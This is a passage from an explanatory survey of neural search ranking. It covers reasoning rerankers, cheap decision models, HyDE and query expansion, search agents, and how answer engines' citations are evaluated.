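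Rerankers can also learn calibration. The 9-billion-parameter reranker that Dinzinger and colleagues trained with an added yes-or-no loss had a calibration error of 0.111, close to Clef-flash's 0.112. Correcting the scores after training is riskier. The team fitted a standard correction, Platt scaling, on MS MARCO queries, which have about one passage marked relevant each. The corrected probabilities were far too low for the TREC queries, which have many relevant passages, and F1 at the same cutoff fell to 8.1 or less.

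### Reasoning before judging

The stronger case for generated text is that it lets a model reason. Models such as DeepSeek's R1 write out intermediate steps before they answer, which has helped greatly in mathematics and programming. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) applied this to reranking in *Rank1*. They collected about 635,000 of R1's written judgments of MS MARCO passages, kept the 386,000 they trusted most, and trained Qwen models to reason the same way before answering "true" or "false".

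For the query "do snow leopards change color", R1 judges a passage stating that the animals' base colour varies from smoky gray to yellowish tan. It answers "false", reasoning that "varies" might mean only that individual leopards differ and that the passage doesn't mention a leopard changing colour. A model that relies on shared words and topic could easily accept this passage.

On BRIGHT, the benchmark of hard forum posts and problems, Rank1 with 32 billion parameters scored 29.4, while RankLLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter reranker that writes no reasoning, scored 13.7. The candidates scored 26.5 in their original order, so Rank1 improved the ranking by 2.9 points and RankLLaMA worsened it by 12.8. The two rerankers also differ in size and start from different language models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap between them.

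Rank1 did worse than its rivals on the nine BEIR datasets tested, scoring 41.7 against 44.7 for monoT5. On the TREC 2019 queries it scored 66.0 with the official grades, against 77.2 for RankLLaMA, but about 18% of the passages in its top ten had no grade. After Weller and colleagues graded those passages and rechecked others, Rank1 led by 80.1 to 76.9. Missing grades are a known disadvantage for new kinds of system, but here Rank1's own developers did the new grading.

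To isolate the effect of reasoning, Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, trained the same Qwen models on the same data with and without written reasoning. The versions without it scored higher at every size they tried, by 4 to 5 points on the TREC queries and 1 to 3 on BRIGHT. Reasoning did help in some areas, such as competition mathematics. But when the team replaced the trained 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's reasoning with a sentence saying it had finished thinking, its BRIGHT score rose from 27.8 to 30.8.

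Jedidi and colleagues attribute the reasoning model's weaker ranking to its scores. Once a model has written that a passage is relevant, the probability that its next word is "true" is close to 1. The reasoning model gave almost no passage a score between 0.1 and 0.9, while the direct model gave 11% of them such a score. A passage that answers half the query therefore gets about the same score as one that answers all of it. The reasoning model was better at sorting passages into relevant and irrelevant than the same model with its reasoning switched off, but it ranked them worse.

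In *Beyond Polarization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the reasoning models by using models of up to 32 billion parameters, better examples of reasoning, finer grades, reinforcement learning and a separate model for the final score. Most of these changes raised the reasoning models' scores, but direct scoring still did better in nearly every comparison. In one experiment, a model gave its verdict, wrote its reasoning and then gave the verdict again. On the TREC 2019 queries, ranking by the first verdict scored 72.7 and ranking by the second scored 68.2.

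Chen and colleagues suggest that words are too coarse to express the small differences between two good passages. They call this view heuristic and do not prove it. The model can still use the passage itself when it gives the second verdict, so the loss may come from how such models learn to answer rather than from a hard limit.

### Reasoning about a whole list

Reasoning has done better in models that order a list of passages, which don't produce probabilities that reasoning can push to the extremes. In *Rank-K*, Yang, Yates and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's reasoning and rankings, and another on the rankings alone. Across two sets of TREC queries and three news collections, the copy trained on reasoning scored 0.525 on BM25's top 20 and the other scored 0.492. With a stronger first stage, the scores were 0.642 and 0.621. Both copies started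 from a reasoning model, which may have put the one trained without reasoning at a disadvantage.

The gain doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning. In *Stop Overthinking*, Liu and Li (2026) show that Rank-K's average answer on the TREC 2020 queries could grow from 835 to 5,131 tokens while nDCG@10 stayed at about 0.642. Rank-K often reaches an order, rechecks it and returns to nearly the same one. Liu and Li retrained it on the shortest of its good answers, which shortened the text by 34% to 37% and lowered the scores by 0.002.

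*QReason* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares most of these systems on BRIGHT. Rank1 judges one passage at a time, while the others order passages in windows. One of the others, *ReasonRank* (2025), learned to reason about a window of passages and then write their order.

| System | Written reasoning | nDCG@10 on BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | – | 30.7 |
| RankZephyr, 7 billion parameters | None | 22.5 |
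| Rank1, 32 billion | For every passage | 28.0 |
| Rank-K, 32 billion | For every window | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion, not trained to rank | None | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5 with QReason | Once per query | 35.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion, not trained to rank | None | 35.5 |
| ReasonRank, 32 billion | For every window | 36.5 |

ReasonRank leads, but by only one point over a newer general model that writes an order without any reasoning. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* describes a 2026 reranker that writes no text at all. It has 3 billion parameters and was trained on ReasonRank's data without the reasoning text, yet it scored higher on average on BRIGHT than ReasonRank's 32-billion-parameter version.

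The row for QReason suggests that generated text may be useful for interpreting the query. Zhang and colleagues found that ReasonRank's reasoning about the same query was over 90% similar from one window to the next, because much of it is about what the query is asking. They train a separate model to write this part once, then add it to the query for every window. This fits the result in *Re³Rank*, where a list of the needed entities lifted a small reranker above both GPT models.

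Reasoning from several angles can also come close to replacing training. In *Think Thrice Before Reranking* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model not trained to rank scored 26.4 on BRIGHT with one line of reasoning, 29.0 with four, and 34.1 when each of the four was assigned a different perspective. A model of the same size with ReasonRank's training scored 35.7.

The strongest models may improve ranking most where relevance is hardest to define. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether a model can pick out earlier papers that might inspire a research project. Results generally improved with the model's reasoning ability, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did best. Weaker models added little and sometimes made the retriever's order worse. However, the test did not compare the same model with and without written reasoning.

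### Cost and speed

A model writes tokens one at a time, while an engine can score many passages at once. Rank-K writes about 2,100 tokens to order 20 passages. Rank1 writes a separate chain of reasoning for each passage, and *ReasonIR* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Rank1 can be a few hundred times slower than a dense retriever of similar size.

Prices differ in the same way. Ranking 100 passages with GPT-4 using RankGPT's method cost $0.596 per query in 2023, or about $600 for 1,000 queries. A current decision model from Perplexity handles 1,000 such queries for $0.20 to $0.40. Language model prices have fallen generally since 2023, which explains part of the difference. The rest comes from using a smaller model and from how decision models are priced, since users of the ones in Gruber's study pay only for input text.

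Gruber compared 31 setups, none of which generates text. Twenty-two use decision models, and nine are dedicated rerankers, mostly commercial services. The overall score below is an average across six groups of test sets, including BEIR and BRIGHT.

| System | Overall | BEIR | BRIGHT | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.426 | 0.438 | 0.137 | – |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2, one question per passage | 0.540 | 0.528 | 0.253 | $1.27 |
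| Perplexity Decider v1.3, one choice among all passages | 0.538 | 0.529 | 0.263 | $0.99 |
| Voyage Rerank 3 | 0.540 | 0.543 | 0.233 | $2.84 |
| Cohere Rerank 4 Pro | 0.540 | 0.547 | 0.235 | $5.05 |

The best decision models match the best commercial services at 20% to 45% of their cost. They are slightly worse on BEIR and better on BRIGHT, where 17 of the 22 setups beat every dedicated reranker. This may not contradict Dinzinger and colleagues' finding that rerankers win, because they did not test BRIGHT, and Perplexity's Decider has 26 billion parameters, close to the size at which they found a tie. Gruber's nearest equivalent to their smaller models is a decision model with 9.65 billion parameters. Overall, it scored about the same as Qwen's 8-billion-parameter reranker but below NVIDIA's reranker of that size.

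Neither decision models nor commercial rerankers are clearly faster. For 100 short passages, most decision models that take all of them in one request answered in 0.4 to 0.9 seconds, and the commercial rerankers in 0.4 to 0.8. With 20 long documents totalling about 160,000 tokens, Perplexity's v1.2 took 7.1 seconds in a single request, and Voyage Rerank 3 took 1.0. Sending one request per document in parallel cut Perplexity's time to about 1.1 seconds. Gruber measured these times from one computer in Europe, so they are only a guide.

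If judgments are this cheap, a search engine could in principle skip the first stage and ask about every document. *Large-Scale Semantic Search Without Embeddings*, a blog post from a developer whose company sells cheap batch processing, proposes this for 2.4 million scientific abstracts. A model would answer yes or no for each one, then compare the accepted abstracts in pairs. The post's example still starts with a keyword search, which found 200 papers. The model accepted 54 and ranked them with 362 comparisons. This took 2 minutes and 14 seconds and cost less than a cent. At that price per call, judging all 2.4 million abstracts would cost at most about $43 per search.

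The result is similar for MS MARCO, using Gruber's figures. Perplexity's v1.2 reads about 200 tokens to judge a short passage, at $0.02 per million tokens, so judging all 8.8 million passages would cost about $35. Judging only BM25's top 100 costs 0.04 cents. Gruber recommends the exhaustive method for literature reviews and due diligence, where one search may be worth $35, but not for searches that need an answer within a second. His 9.65-billion-parameter model judged about 11 short passages per second on a consumer graphics card, so a single search of MS MARCO would take it more than nine days.

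## Generated queries and generated answers around the ranking

Judging every passage in a large corpus takes too long for an ordinary search, so a first-stage retriever chooses the candidates. It can miss the best passage if the user's query is worded differently from the passage. A language model can write a better query before the ranking and write an answer from the results afterwards. In both cases the model generates text, but a retriever or reranker orders the documents.

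### Searching with an invented passage

The OSAP query is a short question, while the passage that answers it is a list of eligible groups. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, proposed asking a language model to write a passage that answers the query, then looking for real passages that resemble it. Their method, called HyDE (short for Hypothetical Document Embeddings), has four steps:

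1. The software sends the query to a language model with an instruction such as "Please write a passage to answer the question".
2. The model writes several passages, which may contain errors. One might say that newcomers qualify after 12 months in Ontario, and another after 24.
3. A dense retriever turns each passage, and the query itself, into a vector, and the software averages these vectors.
4. The engine returns the real documents whose vectors are nearest to the average and discards the invented passages.

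If f(x) is the vector of a text x, and the model writes N passages d₁ to d_N, the formula is:

query vector = (f(q) + f(d₁) + … + f(d_N)) / (N + 1)

Suppose vectors had only two numbers. The query is at (0.2, 0.4), and the two invented passages are at (0.8, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.1), which differ because the passages give different waiting periods. The average of all three is (0.6, 0.4). If the real passage on eligible groups is at (0.8, 0.4), it is 0.6 away from the query but only 0.2 away from the average.

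The two errors cancel out here, which is one reason false details do limited harm. A vector is also too small to record everything in a passage, so Gao and colleagues expect it to keep the general pattern and lose the details, including the wrong ones. The lossy compression that Chiang complained about is useful in this step. The user never sees the invented passages, so an error can at worst lead the engine to the wrong real documents, which is more likely if all the passages contain the same mistake.

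Gao and colleagues used Contriever, a dense retriever that learned which texts are similar without any relevance labels. The table shows nDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Method | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 | TREC-COVID | ArguAna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 50.6 | 48.0 | 59.5 | 39.7 |
| Contriever | 44.5 | 42.1 | 27.3 | 37.9 |
| Contriever with HyDE | 61.3 | 57.9 | 59.3 | 46.6 |
| Contriever trained on MS MARCO | 62.1 | 63.2 | 59.6 | 44.6 |

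HyDE brought an untrained retriever close to one trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled queries. On ArguAna, HyDE used an instruction that asked for a counterargument and did better than the trained retriever.

HyDE's score depends on the language model. On the TREC 2019 queries, it scored 61.3 with a version of GPT-3 but only 48.9 with an 11-billion-parameter Google model. Gao and colleagues recommend HyDE mainly for new search engines, which have no record of past searches to learn from. They expect a trained retriever to take over most queries as those records grow.

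### When invented text makes a search worse

Adding generated text to a query is a form of query expansion, an old technique that used to take the extra words from a thesaurus or from the top results of a first search. Weller, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?*, tested eleven kinds of expansion on 24 retrieval models and 12 datasets. Expansion helped weak models but usually hurt strong ones. On the TREC 2019 queries, HyDE raised the score of DPR, an early dense retriever, from 38.4 to 57.2 but lowered monoT5's from 71.7 to 67.7.

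Weller and colleagues suggest that the extra words make it harder for a strong model to tell the best documents from merely related ones. ArguAna was an exception, since HyDE raised monoT5's score there from 42.4 to 58.2. In most cases, though, it seems sensible to use the generated passage only for first-stage retrieval and give the reranker the user's original query.

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, suspect that many of the passages come from the model's memory, since a model trained on Wikipedia may repeat the sentence the search is meant to find. They tested this on FEVER, a set of claims to check against 5.4 million Wikipedia documents. For 83.5% of the claims, GPT-4o-mini's passage contained a statement that followed from the correct evidence. HyDE's top five results held 40.0% of the evidence for these claims and 23.4% for the others.

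Contriever without HyDE found 26.8%, so Yoon and colleagues conclude that expansion may help little with new or obscure facts. However, the 26.8% is an average over all claims, and the claims that the model knew nothing about may be harder for any retriever.

Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, made a fairer comparison by testing each group of queries with and without expansion. They first checked whether a small Llama model could answer each query, then added a passage written by the same model to the BM25 query. On MS MARCO, this raised nDCG@10 by 4.0 points for queries the model could answer and lowered it by 1.1 points for the rest. On a set of Google questions, it raised the score by 9.4 points for queries the model could answer and 7.4 points for the rest. Expansion can help even when the model does not know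 the answer, but it usually helps less. When the model lacked the knowledge, rewording the query was often safer than adding facts.

Generated text can also narrow an ambiguous query to one meaning. "New in Canada" could describe a permanent resident, a refugee or an international student, and a model that writes only about students steers the search away from the others. Abe and colleagues added generated keywords to BM25 queries for web topics with several meanings. For topics with at least four subtopics, the share of relevant documents in the top 100 fell by 17.4 points, compared with 4.6 points for less ambiguous ones. The top ten results improved in both groups, so a measure such as nDCG@10 would not have shown the loss.

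### Keeping the user's own words

Tests from 2026 suggest that many of these failures come from giving the generated text too much weight. HyDE's formula gives the query the same weight as each invented passage, so with eight passages the query counts for only a ninth of the average. Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs*, tried giving it 40% instead. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 13 BEIR datasets and report nDCG@20:

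| Retriever | No expansion | HyDE, plain average | HyDE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 30.4 | 32.7 | 37.1 |
| Contriever trained on MS MARCO | 40.4 | 40.4 | 43.4 |

The trained dense retriever gains nothing with plain averaging, which agrees with the 2023 results, but gains three points when the query gets more weight. BM25 gains eight points, from 36.5 to 44.5, when the software adds weighted words from the generated passages to the query. With the same generated text, BM25 scores higher than the trained dense retriever.

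Jedidi and Lin also compared invented passages with real ones. They ran BM25 once, had a model pick the most relevant of the top ten results, and took the extra words from those. This scored 43.0, slightly below the 44.5 for invented passages. Real passages scored higher than invented ones when the model judged more than 40 candidates, but this took much longer. They also scored higher, at 46.1, when the ten candidates came from the trained Contriever instead of BM25.

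HyDE lowered retrieval scores in *Query Expansion Should Be Coordinated* (Zhang, 2026). Merged results from BM25 and a newer dense retriever scored 0.457 nDCG@10 across seven BEIR datasets without expansion and 0.411 with HyDE, though the vector search in this version of HyDE used only the generated passages, not the query. Query2doc, which adds the generated passage to the query, scored 0.473. Zhang's own method scored 0.475. It also lets generated text reorder the documents that BM25 finds, but the text cannot add documents that share no words with the original query.

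Barron, Trotter and colleagues (2026), in *Generated Query Expansion Still Helps Strong Sparse Retrieval*, varied the weights given to the original query and the generated text. They used SPLADE-v3, a retriever that searches a word index but uses a neural network to choose and weight the words, including related words that are not in the text. All four kinds of generated text improved its results on all three scientific collections, even though SPLADE-v3 already expands queries. The best gains were between 4.8% and 9.5%. Every setting that gave the original query at least 30% of the weight beat SPLADE-v3 alone, but some that gave it 10% or 20% did not.

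Barron and colleagues then shuffled the words of the generated text, and it worked about as well as before. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the vocabulary, which helps explain why a false statement in a generated passage often does no harm. A passage that gives the wrong waiting period for OSAP still contains "permanent resident", the term the search needs.

### Agents that write and revise their own queries

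HyDE expands a query once. A search agent is a language model that runs a search, reads the results and writes another query, often dozens of times, before it answers. Since an agent can search again when the results are poor, this raises the question of whether it still needs a good ranking.

In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested this on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 questions that each take many searches to answer. They split its corpus of about 100,000 web documents into 2.8 million passages. The agent, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, received the top five passages for each query and could run up to 100 rounds. Recall in the table is the share of the supporting documents that the agent's searches found.

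| Ranking method | Searches per question | Recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen dense retriever, 8 billion parameters | 37.8 | 47.0% | 41.7% |
| The same, with monoT5 reranking the top 50 | 32.9 | 61.4% | 55.9% |
| BM25 | 31.0 | 61.6% | 57.2% |
| BM25, with monoT5 reranking the top 10 | 29.9 | 66.0% | 63.1% |
| BM25, with monoT5 reranking the top 50 | 27.6 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| BM25, with Rank1 reranking the top 50 | 26.9 | 71.2% | 68.7% |

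Adding a reranker helped the agent a lot and reduced the number of searches it needed. With BM25 and monoT5, a reranker from 2020, the small agent came close to an agent built on the much larger GPT-5, which scored 70.1% with the Qwen retriever and no reranker. A second agent, GLM-4.7-Flash, improved from 44.5% with BM25 alone to 58.6% with monoT5 added.

BM25 did well because agents write queries that call for exact matches, such as "61,880" football attendance, with the number in quotation marks. Such queries suit BM25 but are hard for models trained on natural questions. Rank1, which writes out its reasoning, treated the separate keywords "radiation" and "protein" in another query as a single term and then gave an irrelevant passage a score of 0.999.

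To reduce the mismatch, Meng and colleagues had a model rewrite each query as a question, using the agent's latest reasoning to infer what it was looking for. The football query became "What football match had an attendance of 61,880?" In a test with SPLADE-v3 as the retriever, giving Rank1 these questions raised accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3%. BM25 did slightly worse with the questions than with the agent's own keywords, so a search engine could use keywords for BM25 and questions for Rank1.

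BM25's accuracy also depended on its settings. On whole documents, which average about 7,800 tokens, 25.9% of answers were correct with the usual constants of k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4. With k₁ = 10 and b = 1, which penalise long documents more, 50.6% were correct. The higher figure is somewhat inflated because the team chose the constants on the test questions.

Agents do not always revise their queries well. *ITER* (2026), which examined 26,482 recorded agent sessions, reports that successive queries stay similar and return many of the same documents. On average, 7.6 of the top ten results were new at the second search, but only 3.9 from the eighth search onwards. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports that when agents disagreed on a question, the correct ones had made 14 fewer searches on average and had found far more of the documents that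 contain the answer. This does not mean that fewer searches would help, because agents may search longer when they are failing.

Generated queries are most useful when the model writes them after reading some results. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) compared the user's original question with sets of queries that six models wrote before any search. Across 809 questions, the original question found 6.9 to 12.8 percentage points more of the documents containing the answer than any model's queries did. But in another test, an agent that searched step by step found 50.4% of such documents, while a single search that returned the same number of pages found 37.1%.

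An agent also reads differently from a person. It can go through all hundred results, as *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) points out, but it uses its input unevenly. The paper cites an experiment in which highly ranked passages that didn't contain the answer made a model less accurate, while random passages made it more accurate in some settings. nDCG@10 gives partial credit to related passages and less weight to lower ranks, as if a person were reading from the top, so it may not predict how useful a ranking is to an agent.

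### Whether a written answer can replace the list

After the ranking, a model can read the top results and write an answer. Metzler and colleagues wanted this because they considered a list of links a burden on the searcher. The information scientist Chirag Shah and the linguist Emily Bender disagree. In *Situating Search* (2022), written partly in reply, they argue that looking for an answer to a question is only one of many things people do when they search.

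People often start searching without knowing exactly what they need, and learn what to ask by looking through results. The newcomer to Canada may learn from a list of results that "permanent resident" is the official term for her status, and that a university's page gives different advice from the province's. Shah and Bender argue that removing these steps harms people's ability to check information and to learn which sources to trust. It also makes people less likely to find useful things they weren't looking for.

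Their argument is strongest for disputed or open-ended questions, such as whether red wine is healthy, where it matters who makes each claim. It is weaker for simple facts, such as the year a university opened. Metzler and colleagues also wanted answers to cite sources and present more than one view, so the disagreement is partly about whether written answers do this in practice.

In *Search Engines in the AI Era* (FAccT 2025), Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues asked 21 people to compare traditional search with answer engines, which write an answer with citations. Participants asked questions from their own fields of expertise and questions on debated topics. The team identified 16 weaknesses in the answer engines, including answers that left out opposing views, sounded too confident or cited pages that did not support them. The sample is too small to show how often these problems occur.

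### Scoring a written answer

nDCG cannot score a written answer. It needs a list of documents with grades that assessors gave in advance. An answer is a single new text, which the model may word differently the next time, so no existing grade applies to it. It also has no ranks for the formula to discount.

Researchers could apply nDCG to the pages an answer cites, but this would measure only the search. Suppose an answer cites the three best pages on OSAP, with grades of 3, 3 and 2 in that order. The nDCG is 1, even if the answer wrongly says that permanent residents do not qualify.

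If the correct answer is a short fact, a model can compare the written answer with it, as Meng and colleagues did for their agents. For longer answers, researchers usually check individual statements against the cited pages. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) measured citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support their statements. If an answer makes five statements, four have one citation each, and three of those citations support their statements, recall is 60% and precision is 75%.

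Human judges applied these measures to four answer engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. An answer that repeats and cites a false page scores well on both measures, so neither shows whether a statement is true.

The FAccT team followed its user study with an automated test of You.com, Bing Chat and Perplexity. Between 23% and 32% of the relevant statements were not supported by any source the engine listed. The share of citations that supported their statement ranged from 49% for Perplexity to 68% for You.com. Perplexity gave one-sided answers to 83% of the debate questions, while the other two did so about half the time, which supports Shah and Bender's concern. The test covered the engines as they were in 2024, and they have changed since.

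Newer audits suggest better support for individual claims. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get cited by answer engines, describes several. In one, Xu and colleagues (not the team at Octen) classified about 11% of 98,020 claims as insufficiently supported. That is far below the earlier figures, but the audits tested different engines and divided and judged the answers differently, so the gap does not measure progress precisely.

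A citation can support a claim and still come from a poor source. The survey reports that Vykopal and colleagues rated between 71.4% and 86.3% of the cited sources as credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that four popular answer engines cite pages written by AI when people ask about politics, health and the environment. According to the survey, Allaham and Diakopoulos estimated that AI wrote about 16% of the 19,154 pages they could retrieve and classify. They used AI-detection software, so its errors affect the figure, and they could not read 27.1% of the cited addresses because the pages were inaccessible, had been removed or contained no text.
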